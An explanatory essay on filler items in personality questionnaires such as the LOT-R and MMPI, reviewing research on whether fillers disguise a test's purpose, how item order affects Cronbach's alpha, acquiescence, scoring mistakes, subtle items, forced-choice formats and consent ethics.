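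Answers to such questions can mislead in both directions. Some people start to think about the purpose only when someone asks, so a correct guess afterwards doesn't prove that they knew while answering. Others know and won't admit it. In a 1973 experiment by Newberry, a confederate of the researcher told participants about the study beforehand, and between 30% and 80% of them later denied having been told. More of them lied when an experimenter questioned them in person than when they filled in a form. Golding and Lichtenstein found in 1970 that participants admitted more when told that honest answers mattered for the scientific integrity of the study.

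These problems affect versions both with and without fillers, so a comparison between the two is more trustworthy than either percentage alone. If 60% of people name the construct without fillers and 58% with them, the true figures may both be higher, but the fillers have probably not hidden much. The comparison would mislead if fillers made people less willing to admit what they know, perhaps because they feel less sure of it. Kestenbaum and Hammersla also measured how certain their students were, which helps to separate lucky guesses from knowledge.

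Another method is to have people sort the items. Stricker (1967), in *"Test-Wiseness" on Personality Scales*, measured how accurately people could pick out items that belong to the same factor and tell which answer counts toward it. Stricker also measured how much the same people could change their scores when told to fake good or fake bad. Fillers could be tested by sorting too. If respondents reliably separate them from the scored items, the fillers do little to hide what the test measures.

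Ordinary people seem to find it fairly easy to sort questionnaire items by what they measure. In *Analysen der Antwortprozesse* (Krampen, 1987), 30 adults thought aloud about the items of a questionnaire on three aspects of locus of control, then assigned the items to scales. Their groupings matched the intended scales rather well. People who can tell apart three aspects of the same construct would probably have little trouble setting aside a filler question about sport in high school, at least after someone has asked them to look for a pattern.

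## What fillers do to the answers on scored items

Adding or removing fillers can change the answers to scored items even when every respondent knows what the questionnaire measures. This can happen because fillers separate scored items that would otherwise be adjacent, take time to answer, and sometimes describe a desirable quality or a related trait.

### Moving the scored items apart

People tend to answer two similar questions more alike when one comes directly after the other. Gehlbach and Barge (2012), in *Anchoring and Adjusting in Questionnaire Responses*, tested this in three experiments, randomly giving people different versions of a survey. One version grouped the items of each scale together, and another mixed them with items from other scales. For pairs of items that were neighbors in the grouped version, they measured how far apart each person's two answers were, in points on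 the answer scale, and how strongly the two items correlated. Each cell in the table gives the figure for the grouped version first, then the figure for the mixed one.

| Respondents | Average gap between paired answers | Median correlation of paired items | Alpha of one scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 172 trainee and supervising teachers | 0.63, 0.75 | 0.50, 0.39 | 0.89, 0.84 (cultural awareness) |
| 506 university alumni | 0.77, 0.92 | 0.51, 0.40 | 0.76, 0.68 (academic skills) |
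| 136 high school students | 0.76, 0.96 | 0.61, 0.50 | 0.75, 0.48 (anxiety in class) |

These are some of the larger changes in alpha. Many scales changed less, and the alumni's interpersonal skills scale had an alpha of 0.83 in both versions. The items separating a scale's items were themselves scored on other scales, so the experiments tested the effect of distance between items, not the effect of fillers.

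Gehlbach and Barge explain the effect by "anchoring and adjusting". Suppose a respondent has just chosen the fourth of five options. When the next item is similar, they consider the fourth option first and keep it if it seems close enough. The first answer is the anchor, and they adjust too little from it. This saves effort, which would explain why students finished the grouped items in 130 seconds on average, compared with 152 for the mixed ones.

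The other explanation is that grouping questions by topic helps people remember. Gehlbach and Barge discuss work by Knowles from 1988 suggesting that people recall more about a topic as they answer more questions on it. Their answers would then become more consistent because they were better informed, and fillers would do harm by interrupting that recall.

In all three experiments, people gave more similar answers to neighboring items than to items further apart in the same block. Better memory alone should have made all the answers in a block about equally similar. This evidence isn't conclusive, though. In the teachers' survey, neighboring items were also about the same subtopic, so people would probably have answered them alike anyway. Among the high school students, neighboring items in a block did not correlate more strongly than distant ones.

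Ježek, Michele and Gottfried (2022), in *Proximity of Items Does Not Necessarily Affect Their Correlation*, looked for an effect of the distance between items and found none. They gave personality inventories to two samples, of 742 and 205 people, most of them undergraduates, with the items in a different random order for each person. They had expected each answer to influence the next one strongly and later ones much less. Perhaps people copy an earlier answer mainly in an uninterrupted block of items on one subject, and rarely when the subject keeps changing.

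How many items respondents can see at once may matter as much as the order of the items. Peer and Gamliel (2011), in *Too Reliable To Be True?*, randomly assigned 287 students to different layouts of an 18-item questionnaire about enjoying mental effort. Alpha was 0.91 with all the items on one sheet of paper. On a computer, it was 0.83 with one item per screen, 0.68 with two and 0.77 with four. The computer itself wasn't the cause, because in a second experiment with 119 students, alpha was 0.90 on paper and 0.88 with all the items on one screen, but 0.74 with one item per screen.

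Peer and Gamliel think that people who can see their earlier answers check new ones against them. This doesn't explain why alpha was lowest with two items per screen rather than one. The students who saw two items per screen also had unusually similar total scores (a standard deviation of 0.33, compared with 0.56 on paper), and alpha tends to be lower when people differ less. Gehlbach and Barge showed items one at a time to another 78 high school students and found that this did not significantly reduce anchoring.

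A filler on a printed page separates two scored items but leaves the earlier answer in view. If people mostly check their new answers against earlier ones, the filler won't stop them.

### What separation does to alpha

Cronbach's formula for alpha, which Peer and Gamliel reproduce, is:

α = n/(n − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances ÷ variance of the total score)

Take six scored items, each with a variance of 1, and an average correlation of 0.40 between them. The item variances add up to 6. The variance of the total also includes the 15 pairs of items, each counted twice, so it is 6 + 30 × 0.40 = 18. Alpha is therefore 6/5 × (1 − 6/18) = 0.80. When all the items have the same variance, the formula simplifies to:

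α = n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here r is the average correlation between items. If separating the items lowers r from 0.40 to 0.33, alpha becomes 1.98 ÷ 2.65, or about 0.75. By the same formula, the LOT-R's published alpha of 0.78 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.37.

A fall in the average correlation from 0.40 to 0.33 is rather large for six items, because only five of the 15 pairs can be adjacent. In all three of Gehlbach and Barge's experiments, the median correlation between paired items was 0.11 lower when the items were separated. The next table applies that drop to the adjacent pairs only, starting from an average correlation of 0.40.

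| Scored items | Neighboring pairs | Alpha when grouped | Alpha when separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| 6 | 5 of 15 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 9 of 45 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

Alpha can therefore fall most on short scales, whether the fall is a loss of reliability or the removal of inflation. Gehlbach and Barge make the same point about their ten-item scales, where alpha changed little.

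The effect is probably even smaller for the LOT-R. Gehlbach and Barge expect anchoring only between items worded in the same direction, and the LOT-R mostly alternates between optimistic and pessimistic statements. If a researcher deleted the four fillers and kept the order, items 7 and 9 would be the only new neighbors worded in the same direction. A rise of 0.11 in their correlation would raise alpha by less than 0.01. The Hope Scale has no reverse-keyed items, so deleting its fillers could have a larger effect.

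### Why the lower alpha may be more accurate

A wish to seem cheerful can raise alpha without making the score more accurate, and so can a habit of answering in a certain way. Arias et al. (2020), in *A valid and reliable measure of nothing*, simulated 200 respondents in four groups with different answering habits, such as staying near the middle of the scale. Alpha was 0.87, even though no trait influenced the answers. They also describe an experiment by Maul in which real people responded to meaningless Latin placeholder text and to items that contained only a number, and alpha was 0.96 for both.

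Copying from the previous answer could inflate alpha in the same way. Correlations with related measures can test for this, because they should be stronger when a score really contains less random error. Other things being equal, they grow with the square root of reliability. For the students' anxiety scale, √(0.75/0.48) is 1.25, so if the grouped version's higher alpha reflected less random error, its correlations should have been about a quarter larger than the mixed version's.

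Gehlbach and Barge, however, found stronger correlations with other measures when items were mixed in their student and alumni surveys, and no difference in their teacher survey. Across the students' four scales, the median correlation was −0.31 when the items were grouped and −0.45 when they were mixed. In the alumni survey, the medians were 0.35 when grouped and 0.50 when mixed. In the starkest example, the correlation between enjoying a class and trying to see things from the teacher's perspective was 0.14 in the grouped version and 0.50 in the mixed one.

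This is good evidence that some of the extra alpha was spurious, but it's weaker than it looks. Mixing gave the stronger correlation in 20 of 24 comparisons among the students, but all 24 came from the same two groups, of 77 and 59 people, so a chance difference between the groups could affect many comparisons at once. Stronger correlations can also be partly spurious. On several of the other alumni scales, as on the tested scales, people rated how important things were. If mixing the items made alumni rely more on a general feeling that everything is important, the scales would correlate more strongly without being more accurate.

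Zhang and Farh, in *Separating truth from error*, blame the long disagreement over grouping on this sort of confusion. They think researchers have tended to confound true differences between people with systematic error. The disagreement goes back at least to *Item Presentation as an Influence on Questionnaire Validity*, a 1980 field experiment by Schriesheim and Denisi. A better test would compare answers from the grouped and mixed versions with a measure other than self-report, such as the staff ratings of recovery in the bypass surgery study.

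Grouping makes different scales look more distinct in the data, which is why some researchers favor it, but this can be misleading. In *Discriminant Validity Where There Should Be None*, Weijters, De Beuckelaer and Baumgartner (2014) split an established scale that measures one thing into two arbitrary blocks, with unrelated "buffer" items in between. The two halves then looked like measures of two different things.

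Buffer items are fillers by another name, so this result applies quite directly. If a researcher puts all the fillers in the middle of a questionnaire, the scored items before and after them may appear to measure two different traits when they differ only in position. Scattering the fillers should reduce this risk. Weijters (2016), in a video also called *Discriminant validity where there should be none*, advises researchers to report how they ordered their questions.

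Item order can also change the level of the scores, not only their correlations. Pawirosetiko (2022) concluded in *Considering construct strength and personality differences on susceptibility to context effects* that people interpret items the same way in a random order, but that randomizing items inflated scores and grouping them lowered scores. This matters most for a patient whose score is close to a clinical cut-off. It is also a reason to be cautious when comparing scores from a test such as the LOT-R, given without its fillers, with published averages.

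### The cost of extra items

One objection to fillers is that they tire people out. In *Stop With the Questions Already!*, Bowling, Gibson and DeSimone (2022) tested whether people still answer accurately at the end of a long questionnaire. In two experiments, with 244 and 461 participants, they placed the same scales at either the beginning or the end of a questionnaire of more than 300 items. Each participant also recruited someone who knew them to report on the participant's personality, attitudes and behavior.

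The self-reports matched these outside reports about equally well in both positions. If people had stopped reading carefully, the match should have been worse at the end. Agreement with outside reports is stronger evidence than alpha would be, because someone who carelessly ticks the same box all the way down can still produce consistent answers.

The participants may have been more patient than most, since they had agreed to recruit another person. In the second experiment, 94% of those recruited were romantic partners. The results are therefore less reassuring about people with little interest in the study. Still, the LOT-R has only four fillers, compared with 300 items here, and four are very unlikely to exhaust anyone.

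Fillers also add little time to a questionnaire. The high school students in Gehlbach and Barge's third experiment took about seven seconds per item. At that speed, the LOT-R's fillers would take roughly half a minute, and the 20 in the long version of the Empathy Quotient would take a little over two minutes.

A more serious drawback is that fillers take up space the researcher could have used for more scored items. If the LOT-R had ten scored items instead of six, with the same average correlation of 0.40 between items, its alpha would be 0.87 rather than 0.80. Four extra optimism items would make the test's purpose more obvious, but they would also reduce random error. Fillers have to reduce bias enough to make up for the extra random error that comes with fewer scored items.

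### Fillers with content of their own

Fillers have content too. The LOT-R's fillers mention relaxing easily and enjoying one's friends, which most people would be pleased to say about themselves, so a person who wants to look good can agree with these as well as with the optimistic statements. Vautier, Raufaste and Cariou (2003) used this in *Dimensionality of the Revised Life Orientation Test* to investigate an old puzzle about the test.

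The LOT-R was meant to measure one thing but often appears to measure two. Researchers examine this with factor analysis, a method for finding groups of items that people answer alike, and they treat each group as a sign of an underlying factor. On the LOT-R, the three optimistic items often form one group and the three pessimistic items another. The simplest interpretation is that optimism and pessimism are separate traits, so someone can expect both good and bad things, or neither.

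Vautier and colleagues proposed that answers to the optimistic items reflect a wish to present oneself positively as well as optimism. They gave a French version of the test to 442 students and compared two models of the answers. The first had separate but correlated factors for optimism and pessimism. The second had a single optimism factor behind all six items, plus an extra factor behind the three optimistic ones, which they called "faking positive". The second model fitted the data better.

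A better fit doesn't show what the extra factor is, so Vautier and colleagues used the fillers to investigate it. If the factor reflects a wish to look good, people who are high on it should also agree with flattering statements that aren't about the future. The fillers with a positive meaning did correlate with it. Vautier and colleagues concluded that the data don't require splitting optimism into two traits. They also showed that estimates of the test's reliability depend on the model chosen.

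The fillers may be connected to the extra factor in another way. Relaxing easily and not getting upset are signs of emotional stability, and enjoying one's friends is a sign of sociability. People who really are calm and sociable may also be more willing to endorse cheerful statements about the future, without faking anything. Some of the fillers touch on neuroticism (a tendency to worry and get upset). The test's developers knew how closely this trait is related to optimism, since the title of the 1994 paper that introduced the LOT-R refers to distinguishing the two.

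Telling some students to fake good would help show whether the extra factor is a wish to look good. If it is, those students should score higher on it, and their answers to the positive fillers should shift with it. The abstract by Vautier and colleagues mentions no such condition. Their results make the single-trait reading plausible, but a correlation with four fillers isn't enough to justify calling the extra factor "faking positive".

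Item wording is another possible cause. In *Factor structure of the life orientation test and life orientation test-revised*, Moore (2008) distinguishes an item's keying (whether agreement raises or lowers the score) from its framing (whether it contains a negative such as "not" or "rarely"). Moore describes an experiment in which 250 undergraduates rated fictitious supervisors. Statements with negative framing had lower internal consistency, whichever way they were keyed. Two of the LOT-R's three pessimistic items contain "hardly ever" or "rarely", so answers to them may correlate partly because the items are awkward to answer.

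Careless reading would have a similar effect. Moore recounts Schmitt and Stults's argument that some people form an impression of what a questionnaire is about and then answer every item the same way, without noticing the reversed ones. Their mistakes aren't random, so they can create a separate factor for the reversed items. Moore finds research support for both real differences in meaning and this kind of measurement error.

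The position of the fillers is a less likely cause. Optimistic and pessimistic items appear on both sides of the LOT-R's longest run of fillers, items 5 and 6. Weijters and colleagues' result might suggest that this run divides the test in two, but that division would not separate the optimistic items from the pessimistic ones.

A filler's content could also influence the next answer directly. Gehlbach and Barge describe "assimilation effects", in which an early question brings certain thoughts to mind and later answers move toward them, and "contrast effects", in which later answers move away from them. On the LOT-R, people consider whether they get upset easily just before considering whether they count on good things happening. Nobody seems to have measured whether the first item affects the answer to the second.

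### Using fillers to measure acquiescence

Fillers can be useful in the analysis even if they don't hide anything. If a questionnaire contains many statements about unrelated subjects, such as breakfast, maps, opera and swimming, someone giving their real opinions should agree with some and disagree with others. Someone who agrees with nearly all of them probably has a general tendency to agree, and the researcher can allow for this when interpreting the scored items.

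This only works if the tendency carries over from one topic to another. Moore describes a study by Knowles and Nathan (1997), in which 65 undergraduates answered "true" or "false" to 320 statements from 15 personality scales. Across the scales, some students answered "true" or "false" much more often than expected. The test was fairly narrow, since the students answered everything in one sitting and one format.

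Researchers have also written sets of items for this kind of work, such as the one by Greenleaf (1992) that Arias et al. used. Its items make sense individually but are intended to be uncorrelated, so if answers to them correlate, response style is a likely reason.

The simplest estimate is:

acquiescence = average answer to the fillers − midpoint of the answer scale

The researcher does not reverse any answers. Anna, from the scoring example at the start, answered the LOT-R's fillers with 4, 4, 3 and 1. Their average is 3, one point above the midpoint of 2, so she seems to agree rather readily.

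But Anna's scored answers don't fit a strong tendency to agree. Before reversal, they were 3, 1, 2, 0, 3 and 4, an average of 2.2. Half of these statements are optimistic and half pessimistic, so a strong tendency to agree would have pushed the average well above 2. The four fillers are all pleasant statements, so agreeing with them could reflect either acquiescence or contentment. Anna probably agreed with them because she does relax easily and like her friends.

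Measuring a person's tendency to agree takes many fillers, because each answer depends mostly on what the item asks about and only slightly on that tendency. If the tendency makes unrelated items correlate at 0.05, the simplified alpha formula gives a reliability of 0.17 with four fillers, 0.51 with 20, and 0.76 with 60. So a researcher who wants to correct individual scores for this tendency needs far more fillers than most questionnaires have.

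The best fillers for this purpose cover many subjects and sound neither flattering nor embarrassing, though such items do little to disguise a scale about one subject. Fillers are less useful for a balanced scale such as the LOT-R, because its reverse-keyed items already offset acquiescence. According to Moore, Cloud and Vaughan (1970) found in a study of 496 students that a balanced conservatism scale was almost unrelated to a tendency to say yes. Fillers are more useful for a scale with no reversed items, such as the Hope Scale. But the Hope Scale's own fillers are a poor choice, because they are mostly about worry and tiredness, which hopeful people may actually experience less.

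### Dropping fillers and scoring them by mistake

Researchers who want a shorter questionnaire may drop the fillers first, since they don't affect the scoring. The total on the LOT-R still runs from 0 to 24 without them, so the change is easy to overlook. But removing the fillers puts the scored items closer together and eliminates any measure of response style based on the fillers. Researchers who compare the short form with the full one can't attribute a difference in alpha to the respondents alone.

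A short form without the fillers also needs its own scoring key, because removing them renumbers the scored items. The LOT-R's reverse-keyed items 3, 7 and 9 become items 2, 4 and 5. A scorer who used the old key would reverse the new item 3, which is the statement about always being optimistic, and would find no item 7 or 9. Anna's total would then be 13 instead of 17.

The opposite mistake is to count the fillers. The Fetzer Institute warns that the LOT-R's fillers "should not be scored", but someone who hasn't read that might reverse the pessimistic items and add up all ten answers. Anna's fillers would add 12 points and bring her total to 29. An attentive researcher would notice, because 29 is above the maximum. But a gloomier person with 8 points on the scored items and the same filler answers would get 20, which is a possible score and well above the published average for students.

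The mistake is harder to spot if the researcher reports the average per item instead of the total. Anna's correct average is 17/6, or about 2.8, and including the fillers raises it only to 2.9.

Alpha may not reveal the error either. If the six scored items correlate at 0.40 with each other, and the four fillers correlate at only 0.15 with every other item, the average correlation over all 45 pairs is 0.23. But alpha also rises with the number of items, and with ten items it only drops from 0.80 to about 0.75. A researcher could easily accept that value and report scores that are partly about friends and keeping busy.

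## Whether disguised tests are more valid than open ones

Researchers who add fillers assume that people give more valid answers when they don't know what a test measures. Nobody appears to have tested this directly, by giving a questionnaire with and without fillers and comparing both sets of scores with an outside measure. The best available evidence comes from subtle items, which psychologists have argued about since the 1940s.

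The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long true-false questionnaire that clinicians use to assess mental disorders, includes the subtle item "I enjoy detective stories". Widhiarso, Steyer and Perossa (2025) use this item in *Construct-irrelevant item attributes* to explain subtle scoring. If conscientious people turned out to enjoy detective stories more than others do, a test author could count agreement with the item toward a conscientiousness score.

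A subtle item counts toward the score, unlike a filler, though the same statement could be used as either. Adding such a statement to the LOT-R as a filler would leave the six scored optimism items unchanged, whereas replacing those items with subtle ones would change which items make up the score.

### Two ways of choosing items

Subtle items mostly come from the empirical method of building a test, which W. W. Norton's *Personality Assessment* describes. The test developer gives a large number of items to groups that already differ, such as people with and without a diagnosis of depression. Items that the groups answer differently go into the scale, regardless of what they appear to measure. For example, answering "false" to "I sometimes tease animals" adds a point to the MMPI's depression scale.

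The psychologist Paul Meehl defended this method in a 1945 paper, *The Dynamics of "Structured" Personality Tests*. He argued that a psychologist doesn't have to believe what people say about themselves. Answering an item is behavior, and researchers can find out what else goes with it. If depressed people are more likely than others to deny teasing animals, the denial is informative even when it is untrue.

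Plainly worded items depend more on the respondent than items chosen by the empirical method do. W. W. Norton lists four conditions from the psychologist Jerry Wiggins. The item must mean the same thing to the respondent as to its author, respondents must be able to judge themselves accurately, they must be willing to report what they find, and the item must be a valid sign of the construct. The empirical method requires only the last of these. Fillers are meant to make respondents more willing to report accurately, so they can't help someone who misunderstands a question or lacks self-knowledge.

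The main weakness of the empirical method is that groups can differ by accident. *Which Way is Up?*, a critique of the revised MMPI, calls the method "precarious" for this reason. It discusses the depression scale, where answering "true" counts toward depression on 20 items and answering "false" does on 37.

Suppose an author gives depressed patients and a comparison group 500 items that have nothing to do with depression. At the usual 5% significance threshold, about 25 items will differ between the groups by chance. If the author repeats the test with new groups and keeps only items that differ significantly in the same direction, fewer than one would be expected to remain. W. W. Norton includes this repetition in the method. But repetition won't remove items that reflect some other difference between the groups. If the depressed patients are older than the comparison group both times,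 an item about old-fashioned hobbies could pass twice.

Douglas Jackson, who wrote several personality tests, took the opposite position in a 1971 reply to Meehl. He thought test authors should define the construct first and write items whose content plainly expresses it. They could then use statistics to remove items that work poorly or mainly measure the wish to look good. Jackson doubted that empirically built scales were better than scales written by people with little training. When Ashton and Goldberg tested this in 1973, scales written by students compared well with established empirical ones.

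The empirical position has a better argument when the aim is to predict an outcome. Revelle and Garner (2024), in *Alternative metaphors for validity*, argue that a test can predict better when its internal consistency is lower. A formula for items with equal variances shows how this can happen:

correlation of the total with the outcome = n × v ÷ √(n + n(n − 1) × r)

Suppose a test has ten items, each of which correlates with the outcome at 0.15. If the average correlation between items is 0.40, Cronbach's alpha is 0.87 and the total score correlates with the outcome at 0.22. If the average correlation between items is 0.10, alpha falls to 0.53, but the total score's correlation with the outcome rises to 0.34 because the items overlap less and each one adds more information.

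A set of odd items chosen for their link to the outcome may therefore predict it well. But this is an argument for varied content, which ten plain questions about different things can also provide.

### Subtle scores when people fake

In 1948, Daniel Wiener divided the items of five MMPI scales into subtle and obvious ones so that clinicians could compare a person's scores on the two sets. According to Curnyn (1994), in *An Examination of the Relationship Between the Patterns of Subtle-Obvious Item Endorsement*, the scales were Depression, Hysteria, Psychopathic Deviate, Paranoia and Mania, and the purpose was to detect test-taking attitudes. A person who exaggerates their symptoms should agree with many obvious items but not know how to answer the subtle ones.

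For *Subtle-obvious ratings of MMPI items*, Christian, Burkhart and Gynther (1978) later had 138 undergraduates rate how obvious all 566 MMPI items were. The students rated the answers "true" and "false" separately on a five-point scale. Each answer needs its own rating because admitting to a strange experience may be an obvious sign of disorder while denying it reveals little. The MMPI repeats some items, and the ratings of these duplicates correlated at 0.98 for "true" and 0.91 for "false". Researchers can therefore measure subtlety consistently, at least among students.

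People who fake also change their answers to subtle items. Someone who wants to look healthy will probably deny teasing animals because the denial sounds kind, but the MMPI counts it toward depression. Someone who wants to look disturbed may admit to it, which adds nothing to their depression score. Subtle scores tend to rise when people fake good and fall when they fake bad, a pattern psychologists call the paradoxical effect. Widhiarso and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Dannenbaum and Lanyon in which people who pretended to have a disorder scored lower on subtle items.

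The next table illustrates the effect with invented scores for one moderately depressed person, on a scale with 20 obvious and 10 subtle items.

| How the person answers | Obvious items | Subtle items | Total | Obvious minus subtle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly | 8 | 5 | 13 | 3 |
| Faking good | 2 | 7 | 9 | −5 |
| Faking bad | 17 | 3 | 20 | 14 |

Faking good lowers the obvious score by 6 points but raises the subtle score from an honest 5 to 7, so the total falls by only 4. The subtle items make the total look more resistant to faking because their error partly cancels the error in the obvious score.

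This matters for fillers because it shows that people who can't see an item's link to the construct still choose whatever sounds good or bad. Here the scoring key happens to score those answers in the opposite direction. On a test like the LOT-R, where the optimistic answer is also the attractive one, the same habit would raise the score.

The last column of the table shows the obvious score minus the subtle score, which clinicians can calculate using Wiener's keys. This difference clearly separates the three sets of answers, but a severely depressed person who answers honestly might score 17 on the obvious items and 5 on the subtle ones, and the difference of 12 would look much like exaggeration. Intelligence may also affect the comparison. Curnyn reports that Wiener found about equal subtle and obvious scores among men with an IQ one standard deviation above the mean.

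A clinician can use separate scales to look for distortion without disguising the test. Helmes (2009), in *Conventional and Actuarial Methods To Detect Response Distortion on the Basic Personality*, studied this with four groups of 40 psychiatric patients, who answered honestly or tried to appear worse, better or "normal". The "normal" instruction is useful because a patient who wants to leave the hospital may aim for ordinary answers rather than perfect ones.

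Some test developers prefer subtle items because they seem harder to fake. Widhiarso and colleagues describe the results as mixed and note that subtle items are also worse at distinguishing people with more of the construct from people with less. Resistance to faking isn't enough by itself, because applicants may answer an item honestly even if it doesn't measure the construct.

The research on the MMPI didn't settle whether subtle items are valid. Hollrah, Schlottmann and colleagues (1995), in *Validity of the MMPI Subtle Items*, found conflicting results and serious problems with the methods. They concluded that the subtle items lacked strong support, but wanted more evidence before anyone removed them.

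One difficulty is choosing what to compare the items with. *The Predictive Validity of Subtle and Obvious Empirically Derived Psychological Test Items* (Worthington and Schlottmann, 1986) used a nonconformity questionnaire given to 100 male college students. This gives obvious items an unfair advantage, because a student who wants to look respectable can adjust his answers both to those items and to the nonconformity questionnaire. *The validity of MMPI subtle and obvious items in psychiatric patients* (Hovanitz and Jordan-Brown, 1986), a study of 73 inpatients, also used diagnosis, mental status and drug treatment as criteria. These criteria reduce the advantage but don't remove it, since a clinician bases a diagnosis partly on what the patient says.

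### Face validity and subtlety

*Item Subtlety, Face Validity And The Structured Assessment Of Psychopathology* (Holden, 1982) separates two meanings of "disguised". Face validity, in this research, is how relevant an item seems to the setting, such as a psychiatric assessment. Subtlety concerns only the item's link to its own construct. The item about showers in this table comes from the MMPI, where a preference for showers counts toward empathy. The other items are illustrations.

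| | Obvious link to its construct | Subtle |
|---|---|---|
| Looks relevant in a psychiatric assessment | "I feel hopeless most days", for depression | "I often feel dizzy", for suspiciousness |
| Looks out of place there | "I buy things without thinking", for impulsiveness | "I prefer a shower to a bath", for empathy |

Holden gave the Basic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire about psychological problems, to university students. When the students were told to answer honestly, disguised items tended to be less valid, whether the disguise was that they looked irrelevant or that their link to the construct was not obvious.

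This result supports Jackson's position, but students have few severe symptoms, so it may not apply to psychiatric patients. It is also weak evidence about people who are trying to mislead a clinician, since an item that works well for honest respondents can fail when people lie.

Holden tested the case for disguise more directly by giving some students advance information about the test and a reason to distort their answers. Scores were generally less valid when students faked, but the disguised scales were no more valid than the transparent ones when students faked or when they knew about the test beforehand. Holden concluded that the burden of proof should now fall on those who favor disguise.

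Holden looked at five features that might change the relationship between subtlety and validity and found one possible exception. Subtle items tended to do better with more accessible constructs. Optimism is presumably quite accessible, since most people can say whether they expect good things to happen, so the exception might apply to the LOT-R. But a pattern that appears for one of five features could easily be a coincidence, and it would need to be replicated before anyone redesigned a test because of it.

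### How far this applies to fillers

Subtle items have been found to be less valid when people answer honestly, which may be because they are poor measures of their constructs. Fillers shouldn't cause the same loss of validity, because they leave the scored items unchanged.

Holden's results under faking are more relevant, but even they don't rule out a benefit from fillers. Suppose a transparent scale correlates with a diagnosis at 0.40 when people are honest and 0.25 when they fake, while a subtle scale correlates at 0.25 in both cases. The subtle scale would be no more valid than the transparent one under faking, even though its disguise had protected it completely. If fillers could give the transparent scale the same protection, its correlation would stay at 0.40 when people fake.

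Fillers probably disguise a scale less well than subtle items do. A subtle item hides its own link to the construct, while the LOT-R's scored items stay transparent even among fillers. Experiments on Rotter's I-E scale found no sign that fillers hid its purpose or reduced faking. People distort their answers even to subtle items, as the paradoxical effect shows.

Projective tests, such as the Rorschach inkblots, take disguise further than any questionnaire. The respondent says what an ambiguous picture looks like, and the psychologist interprets the answer as a sign of hidden needs or thoughts. W. W. Norton reports that reviews that find these tests somewhat accurate generally conclude that cheaper methods work as well or better. A Rorschach takes about 45 minutes to give and another hour and a half to two hours to score. Inkblot tests differ from questionnaires in too many ways to isolate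 the effect of disguise, but they show that hiding a test's purpose doesn't make it accurate.

### Measures that leave the purpose visible

A researcher can also let respondents see what a test measures but make this knowledge less useful. In a forced-choice item, respondents pick which of two or more statements that sound equally good describes them best. Widhiarso and colleagues give the example "creative or dedicated". Job applicants can easily see which traits are involved, but they can't claim both, and they have to guess which one the employer prefers.

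The statements must be equally attractive for this to work. In many of the I-E scale's pairs they aren't, because the internal statement sounds more confident. Attractiveness also depends on the job. "Creative" might seem the better answer at a design studio, and "dedicated" at an accounting firm.

Forced choice seems to reduce faking in people, and researchers have tried it on language models too. The meta-analysis *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?* (Cao and Drasgow, 2019) found that scores on forced-choice personality tests were inflated only slightly on average when the stakes were high. This is better evidence than any we have for fillers. But it concerns average scores, and the earlier examples showed that a lower average bias doesn't guarantee a more valid score.

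The format also creates a scoring problem. Suppose a test has 20 pairs, and each asks people to choose between a conscientious statement and a sociable one. Someone who picks 14 conscientious statements necessarily picks 6 sociable ones. The two scores will correlate at exactly −1 even if the traits are unrelated, and nobody can score high on both. With more traits the effect is weaker. If k trait scores have equal variances and always add up to the same total, their average correlation must be

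−1 ÷ (k − 1)

which is −0.25 for five traits. Newer statistical models can partly separate a person's level on each trait from their preference for one over another. A researcher who wants to measure only optimism would still need to pair it with other traits. Those extra statements would take up as much space as fillers, but unlike fillers they would affect the score.

Another option is to make each item sound less flattering. Widhiarso and colleagues describe work by Bäckström and colleagues that compares two statements about conscientiousness. "I make plans and stick to them" describes an attractive quality, while "I avoid departing from a plan once I have made one" describes a similar habit but sounds rather stubborn. Conscientious people should agree with both, while people who mainly want to look good should prefer the first. It is equally easy to see what each statement is meant to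 measure. The second may also measure inflexibility, so the test writer has to check that the new wording hasn't changed the construct.

Warnings take even less work, because the researcher doesn't have to rewrite the test. In a 2003 meta-analysis, Dwight and Donovan found that applicants warned not to fake scored about 0.23 standard deviations lower than unwarned applicants. This is modest compared with the inflation in Klehe and colleagues' simulated selection, where conscientiousness scores were roughly 1.1 standard deviations above the comparison group's. A reduction of 0.23 would remove about a fifth of that gap. Results probably depend on the type of warning, and Moon and colleagues' 2025 work compares several.

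Anonymity doesn't always change people's answers, even though it should reduce their motive to look good. *The effects of anonymity on the Holden Psychological Screening Inventory* (1999) compared anonymous and identified responses from 940 male naval personnel to a short questionnaire about psychological problems. Those who gave their identity did not score significantly lower. If the two groups were about equal in size, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.18 standard deviations, so it probably would have detected a moderate or large effect.

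The result is old and comes only from men in one navy, who may not have trusted the promise of anonymity or may have had little to hide. Anonymity is also impossible in most situations where faking is a serious problem, because employers and clinicians have to know who gave which answers.

Researchers can avoid self-presentation by asking other people to rate the person. Connelly and Ones (2010), in their meta-analysis *An Other Perspective on Personality*, found that ratings by others predicted job performance and academic achievement better than self-ratings did. Other people may notice habits that a person overlooks, and averaging several raters' scores reduces the influence of any one friendship or grudge.

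These ratings have their own biases. People who choose their own raters usually choose people who like them. In Bowling and colleagues' second experiment, nearly all the raters were romantic partners. Some traits are also harder for outsiders to judge. They can see whether someone is punctual, but optimism is a belief about the future, and a cheerful colleague may privately expect the worst. Outside ratings are probably more useful for checking a test like the LOT-R than for replacing it.

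### Consent and deception

Researchers who hide a questionnaire's purpose need to consider whether participants have given informed consent. The American Psychological Association's ethics code requires psychologists to tell participants the purpose, expected length and procedures of the research, along with anything else that could reasonably affect their willingness to take part.

The code allows some freedom in how specifically researchers state the purpose. A consent form that describes a survey of "personality and attitudes" is accurate for the LOT-R, even though it doesn't mention optimism. It would be false to call the LOT-R a survey about friendship because one of the fillers mentions friends. In its code for research with people, the British Psychological Society similarly distinguishes withholding some details of the hypothesis from deliberately misinforming participants about the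 purpose. The society also considers how participants are likely to react when they learn the truth. Most people would hardly mind learning that a few questions about keeping busy weren't scored, but they might object strongly if a "lifestyle survey" turned out to be a screening test for mental illness.

The American code allows deception only when the research has significant value and no effective alternative without deception is feasible. Psychologists may not deceive people about research that they can reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. These rules make it harder to justify a false cover story for a personality questionnaire, because researchers could instead use forced choice or neutral wording, which leave the purpose visible.

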